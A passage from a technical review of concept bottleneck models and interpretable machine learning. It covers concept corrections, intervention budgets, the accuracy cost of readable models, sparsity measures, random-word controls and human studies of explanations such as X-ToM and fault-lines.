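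Both rules rely on the detector's probabilities, which is a weakness. If the detector gives obvious stripes a probability of 0.01, their priority is only about 0.006, and the system will probably never prompt anyone to check them. A person who reads the whole list might still notice the error.

### Spreading a correction to related concepts

If the list also included "plain chest", setting "striped chest" to 1 would not change the value for "plain chest", and the classifier might predict a species from a chest marked as both striped and plain. Koh and colleagues avoided such contradictions by correcting related bird attributes as a group, but someone has to define the groups.

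The hierarchy of Uyterlinde and colleagues, in which removing "animal" also removes "dog", provides the relations between concepts automatically. Each concept has a cone in their curved space, and every concept inside that cone counts as a more specific kind of it. The right tolerance for counting a concept as inside depends on how specific the parent concept is. The researchers fitted this relationship to 10,000 pairs of words from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The fit was good but not exact (a correlation of 0.73), so some removals will probably spread too far and others not far enough.

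They tested the method on misclassified images by suppressing a concept that was not in the image but had contributed strongly to the wrong answer. Their model switched to the right class for 19% more images than a flat bottleneck model did. The two models also score concepts differently, so spreading the correction may account for only part of this advantage. Giving the flat model WordNet's relations did not help. WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 concepts for one set of images, and it listed no valid subtypes for any of the most influential ones.

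A hierarchy of kinds would not resolve the contradiction between a striped and a plain chest, because neither is a kind of the other. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that birds differ mainly in local details, such as a spotted wing, which do not form such a hierarchy. Spreading a correction through the hierarchy also makes a person's mistakes do more harm, since wrongly removing "animal" removes every animal on the list.

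### What a limited number of corrections gains

Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy before and after corrections. *Measuring What Matters* sets a harder test by comparing the corrected model with an opaque one:

gain = accuracy after at most b corrected concepts per case − accuracy of the opaque model

The limit b is the correction budget. A bottleneck model that starts seven points behind and improves by five still has a negative gain.

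Each of the benchmark's fictional robots is one of two types, and an opaque model identified the type correctly for 88% of them. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model with each of three lists of concepts. The first list has seven concepts from the rule that determines a robot's type. The second has 12 concepts that people might list after seeing only the training robots. The third has the same 12 concepts, but with training labels from CLIP. The corrections come from the true values, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept, or a language model given the image.

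| Corrections | Rule's concepts, % | Concepts people might list, % | Same list, CLIP labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 77.6 | 71.9 |
| Up to one, true values | 91.8 | 83.5 | 60.8 |
| Up to one, simulated expert | 88.6 | 81.8 | 57.6 |
| Up to one, language model | 83.9 | 80.5 | 59.1 |
| All, true values | 92.0 | 85.7 | 53.6 |
| All, simulated expert | 86.0 | 80.5 | 52.3 |
| All, language model | 83.6 | 80.3 | 53.3 |

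With the right concepts and true values, a single correction gives most of the benefit. An expert who is 80% accurate does best by correcting very little. One correction brings the model roughly level with the opaque model, but correcting every concept leaves it two points behind. This is to be expected if the detector is already more than 80% accurate on many of the concepts.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time, but its corrections were much less useful. Averaged over the first two lists, they gave 11% of the improvement that true values gave, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. The model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, where it did no better than guessing. The detector could not recognise knees either, so this was the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the two correctors'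 gains swapped as well. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a corrector, and developers should instead measure accuracy on the concepts that the system will ask about.

With the second list, even perfect corrections left the model about two points behind the opaque one. The training robots had only six of the ten possible foot shapes, and the list had one concept for each of those six. For the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar shape, the correct value of all six concepts was zero, so correcting them could not indicate whether the feet were pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the model identified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

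On the third list, setting concepts to their true values reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. The researchers then rounded the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1, and this caused most of the same drop. The model had been relying on leakage in the soft values, which any edit destroyed.

A second benchmark includes the cost of the person's time. A model checks whether completed sudoku boards are valid and defers to a person when it is unsure. Its 27 concepts are rules such as "row 5 contains every digit once", and its usefulness is

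work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of the rules a person checks

On blurry boards, with a target of 99% accuracy, the ordinary bottleneck model saved 58.8% of the work without any help. Checking up to three rules on each deferred board raised this to 66.6%. With all 27 rules checked, the model decided 88.5% of the boards, but the work saved was still 66.6% because the extra checking took as much work as the extra decisions saved. The opaque model saved only 4.3% because it was rarely confident enough to decide.

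### Corrections from stored labels

Real photographs aren't generated by a rule that gives the true concepts, so simulations on them use stored labels as corrections. Shi and colleagues did this with their multimodal model. No particular concept value in that model obviously means "present", so for each concept the labels marked present, they added an amount based on δ, the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept values.

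| Edit | ImageNet, % correct | Birds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74 | 76.46 |
| Add 0.5δ | 87.06 | 83.16 |
| Add δ | 84.69 | 77.22 |
| Add 2δ | 77.26 | 71.74 |
| Replace all values with yes-or-no labels | 49.41 | 58.64 |
| Add 0.5δ to mismatched concepts | 81.08 | 53.54 |

The mildest edit corrected 41% of the errors on ImageNet and made only 2.7% of the right answers wrong. On the bird images, it corrected 61% of the errors and made 9.9% of the right answers wrong. Stronger edits made more of the right answers wrong. Replacing every value with a yes or no was worse still, partly because the labels missed many concepts that were in the image. When people checked a sample of strongly active concepts that the labelling had not looked for, they found that 72.9% were present.

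The last row of the table shows a control in which Shi and colleagues shuffled which concept each label referred to, while keeping the number of labels per image and the overall frequency of each concept the same. The improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on matching the right names to the right values.

The control does not rule out that the labels reveal the true class. The object detector behind the training labels looked only for concepts on the true class's list. If the test images were labeled the same way, each label is also a hint about the class. Such hints seem to help a lot. In another test, when Shi and colleagues removed every concept not on the true class's list, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%. That gain is nearly as large as the best edit's, although the test used no information about the particular photograph beyond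 its class.

Cagliyan and colleagues used the true class more directly. Their classifier reads captions, and they added to each caption the phrase most typical of the image's true class. In each dataset, they tested this on the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on everyday objects and animals, and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. The added phrase need not describe the photograph, so the caption for a bird seen from behind could mention a striped chest. Adding a typical phrase from a wrong class would show how easily a mistaken user could mislead the classifier.

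Like Koh and colleagues' concept corrections on bird images, these simulations show what ideal corrections could achieve rather than what users actually achieve.

### Making a correction last

Editing the values for one photograph affects only that photograph. If the detector misses stripes whenever a bird is in shade, the photographer has to make the same correction every time. A lasting correction changes the system itself, so it also affects cases that nobody has looked at.

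In Shi and colleagues' model, each class has its own concept values, so editing them affects all later images. The model was mistaking barber chairs for barbershops, partly because the concept "a customer" had a higher value for "barbershop". This difference came from the language model used to make the training labels, which rated "a customer" as closer to "barbershop" (0.36) than to "barber chair" (0.31). Setting the two class values equal corrected five errors in a sample of 100 images and caused two new ones.

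A lasting correction can also make later ones useless. Suppose the developer of the sparrow classifier finds that its cap detector is no better than chance and sets the weight for the cap to zero. The classifier may become more accurate, but the photographer can no longer change its answer by correcting the cap. *Measuring What Matters* tested this with the robots' knees by preventing the weight for knees from being negative. Its true value was negative, so the constraint made it zero. Accuracy before corrections improved, because the model no longer used a detector that was no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint. The unconstrained model ended up more accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy before corrections would have chosen the wrong model.

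Setting the label predictor by hand works better when the developer knows the rule for certain. A sudoku board is valid only if all 27 conditions hold, so the researchers could write that rule themselves. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, the model with the handwritten rule lost no accuracy. A bottleneck model that had to learn the rule lost about five points, and the opaque model lost about 20.

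**Removing concepts.** Deleting a concept has little effect on accuracy if others carry the same information. Shi and colleagues ranked their 4,751 ImageNet concepts by importance and kept the top 2,000, and accuracy stayed at about 81.7% even without retraining. Their bird model had only 370 concepts, and removing the 70 lowest-ranked ones reduced its accuracy from 76.5% to 68.4%, so even low-ranked concepts mattered there. Retraining on the remaining 300 raised accuracy only to 70.7%, slightly below the 72.4% of a model retrained on 300 concepts chosen at random. These tests removed many concepts at once, whereas a user would more often want to delete one concept that misleads the model. If many correct answers also depend on that concept, deleting it could cause more errors than it fixes.

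A system can save each correction together with the model's internal values for the image, then apply it again when a similar image arrives. David Steinmann and colleagues proposed a memory of this kind for concept bottleneck models in 2024. Deciding which images are similar enough is difficult. Suppose a stored correction to "striped chest" matches 100 later photographs, of which 80 show song sparrows with the same missed stripes and 20 show chipping sparrows in similar shade. Reusing the correction could fix the 80 song sparrow answers but make the other 20 wrong. If the original correction was a mistake, the system would keep applying it until someone noticed.

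**Retraining on corrected labels.** Retraining can teach the detector to handle new cases, but it may change other concepts too. Shi and colleagues retrained their ImageNet model after changing labels from "absent" to "unknown" for concepts that nobody had looked for. Accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.4%, but on average 106 more of these concepts per image had values above 0.5, and removing them all changed 31% of the model's answers. Anyone who retrains a model therefore has to check its concepts again, even if its accuracy is stable. Delfosse and colleagues' correction in Pong also required new training.

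**Editing an and-or graph.** Suppose a bottle-opening robot has an or-node that chooses a plain twist with probability 0.7 and a push followed by a twist with probability 0.3. If a user deletes the plain twist because it failed on a child-proof cap, the other branch's probability rises to 1, and the robot will push down on every cap, including those that only need a twist. If the user instead adds a third branch with probability 0.2, the original two fall to 0.56 and 0.24. Neither edit makes the robot match its method to the cap. For that, the user has to add a relation between the type of cap and the branch, or rely on the robot's sense of touch to choose.

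Edmonds and colleagues did not test such edits on their robot. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' part finder, which located parts better after it received more answers. Some of those answers added branches to its graph, so the result supports adding branches to a graph used for recognition. Deleting a branch from a robot's plan could have different effects.

### Correcting what a robot team values

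A robot can perceive everything correctly and still choose a plan that its user doesn't want. The UCLA team's scout game addresses this problem by using the commander's replies to proposed plans to correct the scouts' estimate of how much each goal matters. *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (Yuan et al., 2022) reports experiments with the game.

A simplified example shows how a rejection can change the weights. Suppose the scouts consider two possibilities equally likely. Either the commander gives time a weight of 0.8 and resources 0.2, or the reverse. They propose a detour that costs one unit of time and gains one unit of resources. Its value is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 to a commander who prefers speed and +0.6 to one who prefers resources. Suppose also that

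P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × value))

A commander who prefers speed then accepts the detour with probability 0.23, while one who prefers resources accepts it with probability 0.77. If the commander rejects it, the probability that the commander prefers speed rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If the commander also rejects a second, similar detour, that probability reaches 0.92, and the scouts should start proposing faster routes.

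The commander's replies also depend on what the scouts seem to believe. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes how people in Yuan and colleagues' setting estimate what the robots believe the true goals are and correct them accordingly. A commander who sees that the scouts overrate resources might reject an acceptable detour to correct them. If the scouts explain their current priorities, the commander can give more useful corrections. The scouts can also interpret a rejection better if they consider what the commander thinks they believe.

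The game has a true set of values, so the researchers could measure whether both people and robots learned. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Yuan and colleagues examined how well people estimated the robots' values and how close the robots' values came to the true ones, and found evidence that both did learn. This is direct evidence that people's feedback can correct a readable part of an autonomous system while it works, although that part is only a short list of weights.

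Accepting and rejecting plans can only change the importance of goals that are already on the list. Suppose the commander rejects detours because they pass too close to a village, but the list has no goal for avoiding villages. The scouts may conclude that the commander is in a hurry and propose a faster route that passes even closer. Rejecting a plan also can't show a scout that it has mistaken a rock for a bomb, so the commander would need a way to correct that concept directly.

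Outside a game, there may be no true set of weights to learn. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, the person and the robot each have their own weights. Bhat (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked whether a robot should always adopt the person's values. In simulations, matching the person's values mattered for trust when the task was risky overall. In the experiments, when the robot started without a good estimate of the person's values, adapting to the person during the task improved trust and the person's view of the robot's performance. There is less reason to make the person correct a robot that already has a good estimate.

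## Measuring what readable concepts cost in accuracy

DARPA planned its explainable AI program around the idea that readable systems tend to be less accurate. Its chart plots the learning performance of machine-learning methods, including and-or graphs, against their explainability. Gunning and Aha write that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate.

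The chart contains no measurements. Gunning and Aha call it "notional", and DARPA's slides use the same word on the explainability axis. The chart names no task or dataset and gives no unit for explainability, so nobody could check where a method belongs on it. Measured results don't follow a single curve. The bottle-opening robot succeeded more often with its readable grammar than without it. Interpretable filters made networks worse at recognising one kind of animal but better at telling six kinds apart. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models were about as accurate as the opaque one on X-rays but less accurate on birds.

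### The dispute over the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that making a model readable often doesn't reduce its accuracy. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. She also argued that comparing models on one fixed dataset misses part of the benefit of readable models. Developers who can read a model notice errors in the data, fix them and train again, so the readable model may end up more accurate. *Transparent AI* (2025) cites later work by Rudin and colleagues for the claim that interpretable models can match or outperform opaque ones in many high-stakes applications.

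Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr gave a reason to expect this. Many models may fit a dataset almost equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Suppose one model in 1,000 is simple enough to read, and the proportion is the same among the most accurate models. If 100 models come close to the best accuracy, the chance that at least one of them is readable is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If 10,000 come close, the chance is above 99.99%. This calculation only illustrates the argument, because real models are not random draws. A developer would also still need a way to find the readable model.

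The usual reply is that images, sound and text differ from tables. A blood pressure column is already a concept, because people have named and measured it. A single pixel means nothing, so a short formula over pixels is unlikely to recognise a sparrow, even if many neural networks can do so equally well. *Transparent AI* accepts that the gap may be larger for such data. Rudin's argument can still apply to the label predictor, which receives named values just as a model for tables does. With images, the dispute is therefore mostly about the concept detector and the choice of concepts.

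### Evidence from tables

One readable model for tables is the generalised additive model, which computes

prediction = f₁(column 1) + f₂(column 2) + f₃(column 3) + …

Each f can be plotted as a curve, so each column's contribution is easy to see. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many columns. A small example of such a combination is the rule that exactly one of two valves must be open. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, generally outperform deep networks on tables, according to the same paper. A developer who compares a readable model only with a neural network may therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost by choosing the readable model.

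*XNNTab* (2025) presents a more complex alternative, a neural network for tabular data with readable internal features. It was slightly less accurate than two opaque tree-based methods on one dataset, and about as accurate as every opaque model in the main comparison on two others. A further comparison is weaker evidence because it used accuracies from other papers, whose models were trained differently.

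Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world tabular datasets. For predicting numbers, the best methods were usually explainable boosting machines, which add together curves built from small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Methods that explicitly search for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train. Results like these help a developer choose a strong readable model. Comparing an opaque model with a weak readable one would exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable.

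### A fair comparison

A fair comparison changes only the requirement that the concepts be readable:

1. Use the same training, validation and test examples for both models.
2. Build both on the same underlying network.
3. Spend the same effort on tuning each.
4. Train each several times from different random starting points, and report the average and the spread.

Uyterlinde and colleagues' ImageNet results show why a bottleneck model should be compared with an opaque classifier that uses the same underlying network. An opaque linear classifier reached 65.4% accuracy with features from a network trained on 20 million images, and 78.5% with features from one trained on 400 million. A label-free bottleneck model on the second network reached 73.8%. It was 4.7 points less accurate than the opaque classifier on the same network, but would seem 8.4 points more accurate if compared with the classifier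 on the first network.

Repeated training doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. For a model that is about 75% accurate, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 1.1 points on the test set of about 5,800 bird photographs, and 2.2 points on 1,500 images. Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than these margins imply, but a gap of half a point would still be weak evidence that one is more accurate.

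### Three accuracies

A single figure for the gap doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Measuring the accuracy of the opaque model, of a label predictor given true concept values, and of a label predictor given the detector's values separates two possible causes:

loss = (opaque − true concepts) + (true concepts − predicted concepts)

Here are two invented classifiers, with accuracies in percent.

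| Classifier | Opaque model | True concepts | Predicted concepts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90 | 94 | 84 | −4 + 10 = 6 |
| Skin lesions | 90 | 82 | 80 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

The bird classifier would beat the opaque model if it detected its concepts correctly, so its list of concepts is good enough. The shortfall comes from the detector, and the developer should look for better labels or more training images. Adding concepts would only create more chances for detection errors. The skin classifier loses just two points to detection errors, but even with a perfect detector it would be eight points less accurate than the opaque model. Either its list of concepts leaves out too much information, or its label predictor is too simple to use them. Training a more flexible label predictor on the true concepts would help show which explanation is right. If accuracy rose from 82% to 89%, the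 list would be nearly sufficient.

For the middle figure, the developer should train a new label predictor on true concept values. A jointly trained predictor may rely on leakage, like the model whose accuracy on coloured shapes fell to 33% when it received true concepts. The concept labels must also describe individual images, so the majority-vote labels in the standard bird data are unsuitable. If accuracy is higher with predicted concepts than with true ones, the developer should suspect leakage.

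When a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts, there are no true values to use. *AnyBottle* offers a partial substitute. The method repeatedly adds the concept that best accounts for what the current set fails to reproduce in an opaque model's output. After each addition, it computes

explained variance = 1 − variance of the part not reproduced / variance of the opaque model's output

If this figure stops rising well below 1, the available concepts probably lack something that the opaque model uses. The calculation assumes a linear relation between concepts and output, so a nonlinear relation could also keep the figure low.

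### Limiting the concepts behind each answer

A bottleneck model can be accurate even when its concepts mean nothing, because a long enough list of random ones can reproduce an opaque linear classifier. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a limit on the error when there are fewer concepts than features:

average squared error ≤ λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

Suppose an opaque classifier has weights w over d features. On average, k random concepts, each a random mixture of the features, can reproduce a share k/d of the squared length of w. The missing share is 1 − k/d, and multiplying it by λ_max, the largest variance of the features in any direction, gives the most error it could cause. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve this limit. The classifier's accuracy may recover with fewer concepts, because the right class only has to score higher than the others.

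Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts, or NEC:

NEC = non-zero weights in the label predictor / number of classes

A model with 112 concepts and 200 species has an NEC of 112 if it uses every weight. At an NEC of 5, it has 1,000 non-zero weights instead of 22,400. Developers reach a target NEC by adjusting the penalty on the weights.

This limit can greatly change how methods compare. Shi and colleagues applied an NEC of 5 to several earlier methods, all using the same version of CLIP. One of them, LM4CV, normally has a short list of concepts but lets every decision use all of them. Limited to five concepts per class, it identified 3.6% of the birds and 3.8% of the ImageNet images. Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM reached about 60% on both.

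The NEC is less suitable when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to at most 15 concepts, even if the images within a class vary widely. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* proposes the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which measures sparsity one decision at a time. A concept's contribution is the size of its value multiplied by its weight. The NCC is the smallest number of concepts that together make up a chosen share of the total contribution, averaged over images and classes.

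Suppose six concepts contribute 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a model's decision about an image. The largest three supply 90% of the total and the largest four supply 96%, so if an explanation must cover 95%, it needs four concepts. A different image could use four other concepts, so the model can keep a long list while each explanation stays short. The omitted concepts could still decide the answer when two classes have almost equal scores.

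The next table shows how much the limit affects accuracy. It gives Uyterlinde and colleagues' results for their model at different NECs and for an opaque linear classifier on the same network. SUN397 contains photographs of scenes, and CIFAR-100 contains small images from 100 categories.

| Images | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Best | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 44.3 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
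| SUN397 | 49.3 | 58.3 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | 17.9 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 65.4 |

On ImageNet, the same method loses 7.3 points of accuracy at its best and 47.5 points with five concepts. Reporting only the best figure would make the loss look small, but the explanations behind that figure are hard to read. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in accuracy as the number of concepts falls, both for an ordinary bottleneck and for one with a hierarchy of decisions.

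The total number of concepts in a model is a separate choice from the number used for each answer. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports that average accuracy on three image datasets was reasonable with 50 concepts and improved little beyond 300. Someone auditing the entire model would prefer the list of 50, but the number of concepts used for an answer matters more when checking only that answer.

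A fixed limit also allows the same number of concepts for easy and hard images. *AnyBottle* describes a label predictor that uses concepts in a set order and can stop once its confidence in one class is high enough. During training, the method randomly cuts off the end of the list, so the predictor learns to work with however many concepts remain. It may then need two concepts for an obvious song sparrow and 20 for a bird in shadow. Such models should be compared by their average number of concepts as well as their accuracy.

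### Random words as a control

Keeping the number of concepts low doesn't guarantee that their names matter. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested this by replacing the concepts in bird classifiers with random words, and VLG-CBM still came close to the opaque model's accuracy at an NCC of only 1.5.

The training labels explain this. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes that have it on their lists. If the random word "teapot" is on the song sparrow's list, the detector can learn it only from photographs of song sparrows, and that one concept is then enough to identify the species. When the researchers labelled every concept on all the images, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did only slightly better at low NCCs.

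This weakens the evidence for VLG-CBM. Srivastava and colleagues reported that it beat earlier methods by 4 to 51 points at an NEC of 5, but some of that lead may come from the class information in its labels. The shortcut does save a great deal of computing, since checking every concept on every ImageNet image with the same object detector would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* presents a cheaper way to avoid the shortcut. Its model, M-CBM, needs labels on only about 1,000 images per concept, drawn from across the classes. Labelling by a multimodal language model cost $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet. On birds, M-CBM was more accurate with its real concepts than with random words at NCCs of 3 to 5, but the two were about equally accurate at 10 or more. The bird classifier's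 accuracy at an NCC of 10 is therefore no evidence that its concepts mean what their names suggest, even though an NCC of 10 still sounds like a short explanation.

Developers can run this control on their own models, but the random words should go through the same labelling and training steps as the real concepts. A test that randomises only the detector's weights would miss class information in the labels.

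### Gaps in current models

These 2026 results are accuracies in percent, measured at a stated limit. The limit is an NCC of 5 for M-CBM and five concepts for each comparison between an image and a class for Shi and colleagues' model.

| Model | Images | Readable | Opaque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | Birds | 73.7 | 76.7 | 3.0 |
| M-CBM | Skin lesions | 72.8 | 79.4 | 6.6 |
| M-CBM | ImageNet | 72.2 | 76.2 | 4.0 |
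| Shi and colleagues | Birds | 75.0 | 84.5 | 9.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Textures | 75.6 | 82.1 | 6.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Pets | 91.2 | 95.1 | 3.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageNet | 81.9 | 83.9 | 2.0 |

M-CBM's results are the best evidence here that keeping explanations short can lower accuracy by only a few points, because the researchers also ran the random-word control on the birds. Older methods lost much more under the same limit. The label-free model was 18.6 points behind the opaque model on birds and 14.0 points behind on ImageNet. Allowing M-CBM more concepts helped most on skin lesions, where its average accuracy over limits from 5 to 30 was 75.5%. Some skin diagnoses apparently require more evidence than five concepts can provide.

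Shi and colleagues' small gap on ImageNet is harder to interpret because their labels come from class-specific lists, like VLG-CBM's. Their model also loses much more accuracy on classes it wasn't trained to recognise. In that test, which used a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, its accuracy on birds was 36.3%, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. They suggest that the general vocabulary lacks some of the details that distinguish bird species.

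The last column is not a fair ranking of the models, because they use different underlying networks and an NCC of 5 allows more variety across images than an NEC of 5. Even the opaque models' accuracy on the bird dataset ranges from 76.7% in the table to 91.9% in Galliamov and colleagues' experiments. Their standard jointly trained bottleneck model with soft values was 21.1 points less accurate than their opaque model, while Koh and colleagues' joint model was only 2.4 points less accurate than its own opaque counterpart. Both teams used bird attributes that people had labelled, so much of the difference probably comes from how they built and trained the models.

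Changing the training can also shrink the gap. On aPY, a set of photographs of objects and animals, Galliamov and colleagues' opaque model scored 86.6% and their soft joint model 79.7%. Adding their penalty on information about the image raised the bottleneck model to 86.0%. They did not limit the number of concepts per decision, so the result does not show that a model restricted to short explanations can come this close to an opaque one.

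### When a loss is worth accepting

*Transparent AI* recommends interpretable models especially in fields such as medicine, and accepts opaque ones for lower-risk uses such as targeted advertising if they are properly monitored. But when the stakes are high, errors also do more harm. A 6.6-point loss in accuracy on 1,500 skin images means about 99 more wrong answers. Accepting that loss makes sense only if doctors who read the concepts can prevent more harm than the extra errors cause. The type of error also matters, since missing a melanoma is worse than sending a harmless mole for a second look.

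Accuracy with the true concepts is roughly the highest accuracy that corrections can achieve. Correcting every concept could raise the invented bird classifier's accuracy from 84% to about 94%, above the opaque model's 90%. The skin classifier's accuracy could rise only from 80% to about 82%. Even if people corrected all its concepts, it would still be less accurate than the opaque model alone, so the developer should improve the list of concepts or use the opaque model.

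Even when the limit is high enough, people have to fix more answers than they spoil. Suppose an opaque model is 90% accurate and a bottleneck model 87%. A person reviews the 20% of cases in which the bottleneck model is least certain, and 40% of its answers there are wrong. If the person's corrections fix half of these and spoil 5% of the right ones, accuracy rises by

0.2 × (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.034

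or 3.4 points, to 90.4%. If the corrections spoil 15% of the right answers, the gain is only 2.2 points and the total is 89.2%. The first reviewer recovers more than the bottleneck lost and the second does not, although both fix the same number of errors.

In Shi and colleagues' simulation, corrections raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 87.1%, above the opaque model's 83.9%. On birds, the corrected model reached 83.2%, slightly below the opaque model's 84.5%, even with stored labels that may have hinted at the class.

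A small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile even if nobody corrects the concepts, as long as the system will be used in conditions unlike its training data, such as the shuffled backgrounds in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment. A developer who expects such changes should include them in the test. If conditions are stable and nobody will read the concepts, as in an app that sorts millions of holiday photographs, there is little reason to give up even one point of accuracy.

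People can also overrule an opaque model. In the example above, the bottleneck model reached 90.4% accuracy with a careful reviewer. If the same reviewer could raise the opaque model's accuracy from 90% to 92% by checking its least certain answers, without seeing any concepts, the opaque model would still be the better choice.

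## Testing whether people decide better with the concepts

A reviewer who can read and edit a model's concepts may decide no better than one who sees only its answer. Simulated corrections can't show whether the concepts help, because real people skim, get tired and misjudge. To find out, researchers have to give people the same cases with different kinds of support and compare their decisions.

### What to measure

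People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people played Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model and then rated its explanations from 0 to 1. One group saw only an accurate model's recommended moves, with no explanation, yet its average rating was 0.74, the same as that of some groups who could read and edit the concepts.

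Four other measures are more useful:

- the accuracy of the person and the system together, compared with the accuracy of each alone;
- resistance to the system's errors, or how often the person decides correctly when the system is wrong;
- how well the person predicts the system's answers to new cases;
- justified trust, or how well the person can tell which cases the system will get right.

A person using a system can reach high joint accuracy without catching any of the system's mistakes. For example, if the system is right in eight cases out of ten, someone who copies every answer scores 80%. Predicting what a system will do is also different from knowing whether it will be right, as in the medicine-bottle experiment.

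Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, divide justified trust into two parts:

justified positive trust = share of the system's right answers that the person expects to be right

justified negative trust = share of its wrong answers that the person expects to be wrong

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right. One user expects it to be right on 64 of those 80 and wrong on 15 of the other 20, so her positive trust is 80% and her negative trust is 75%. Another user always expects it to be right, so his positive trust is 100% and his negative trust is 0%. He predicts correctly in 80 cases and she does in 79, but only she would catch any of the system's errors. Adding the two percentages gives a fairer comparison, with 155% for her and 100% for him. Users whose expectations are unrelated to the case score about 100%, however much they trust the system.

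### Explanation as a dialogue

The UCLA team designed the X-ToM dialogue framework to increase justified trust. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes.

The dialogue takes place in a game. The machine has a photograph of a person. The player sees only a blurred copy and has to work out, for example, whether the person is running or walking. The player asks questions such as where the left arm is, and the machine replies by unblurring a small circle of the image. It uses an and-or graph of the human body to find a part by detecting it directly, assembling it from smaller parts (an upper body from a torso and two arms), or inferring it from a larger one (a leg from the outline of the lower body). After each reply, the machine updates its estimate of what the player understands and uses it to choose what to reveal next. The researchers trained it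 to make these choices in games with about 2,400 online workers.

Afterwards, players see new, unblurred photographs and predict which body parts the machine will detect and which it will miss, for each of the three ways of finding them. Akula and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people to three groups: one used the X-ToM dialogue, one saw only the machine's answers, and one saw the answers with importance maps. The dialogue group had significantly higher positive and negative justified trust than either of the others (p < 0.01). The group that saw importance maps did no better than the group that saw only the answers.

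This is good evidence that the dialogue as a whole helps, but weak evidence that estimating the player's beliefs does, because the dialogue group could also ask questions and see how the machine put the body together. A fourth group that used the same dialogue with replies that ignored the player's beliefs would have separated these effects.

### Fault-lines

CX-ToM includes such a comparison, but its explanations are fault-lines. A fault-line is the smallest set of concepts that, when added to or removed from an image, changes a network's answer to a chosen alternative. For example, changing "goat" to "sheep" might require adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

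The method works on a finished opaque network. It collects the image regions that most influence the network's answers and groups similar ones into clusters, each of which serves as a concept. To find a fault-line, it changes the network's internal values so as to minimise

a · D + b · (total change to concepts of the original class) + c · (total change to concepts of the alternative class)

D is a penalty for failing to reach the alternative class, and a, b and c weight the terms. The last two terms keep the list short by penalizing every change. In effect, a fault-line is an intervention that the program computes itself. But the user gets no list of concepts to edit, and Akula and colleagues had to remove noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand.

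With 80 classes, every label has 79 alternatives, so the system has to choose which contrast to show. Suppose it has labelled a photograph "woman". A contrast with "deer" is useful if the user doubts that the network can recognise people at all, but a contrast with "man" is more informative if the user already accepts that. The researchers trained the system to make this choice using interactions with 15 people, rewarding contrasts that led to correct answers about the network in few turns.

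In the main experiment, each person studied a network's answers to 25 images with one type of explanation, then predicted the class the network would give each of eight new images. Each group had either 12 people with no background in computer vision or five people with one. The table shows some of the methods.

| Explanation | Non-experts, % | Experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| CAM, a heat map | 24.0 | 37.1 |
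| LIME, which highlights influential regions | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| TCAV, the importance of named concepts | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| CVE, image regions to swap | 50.9 | 64.5 |
| Fault-lines without a model of the user | 69.1 | 70.5 |
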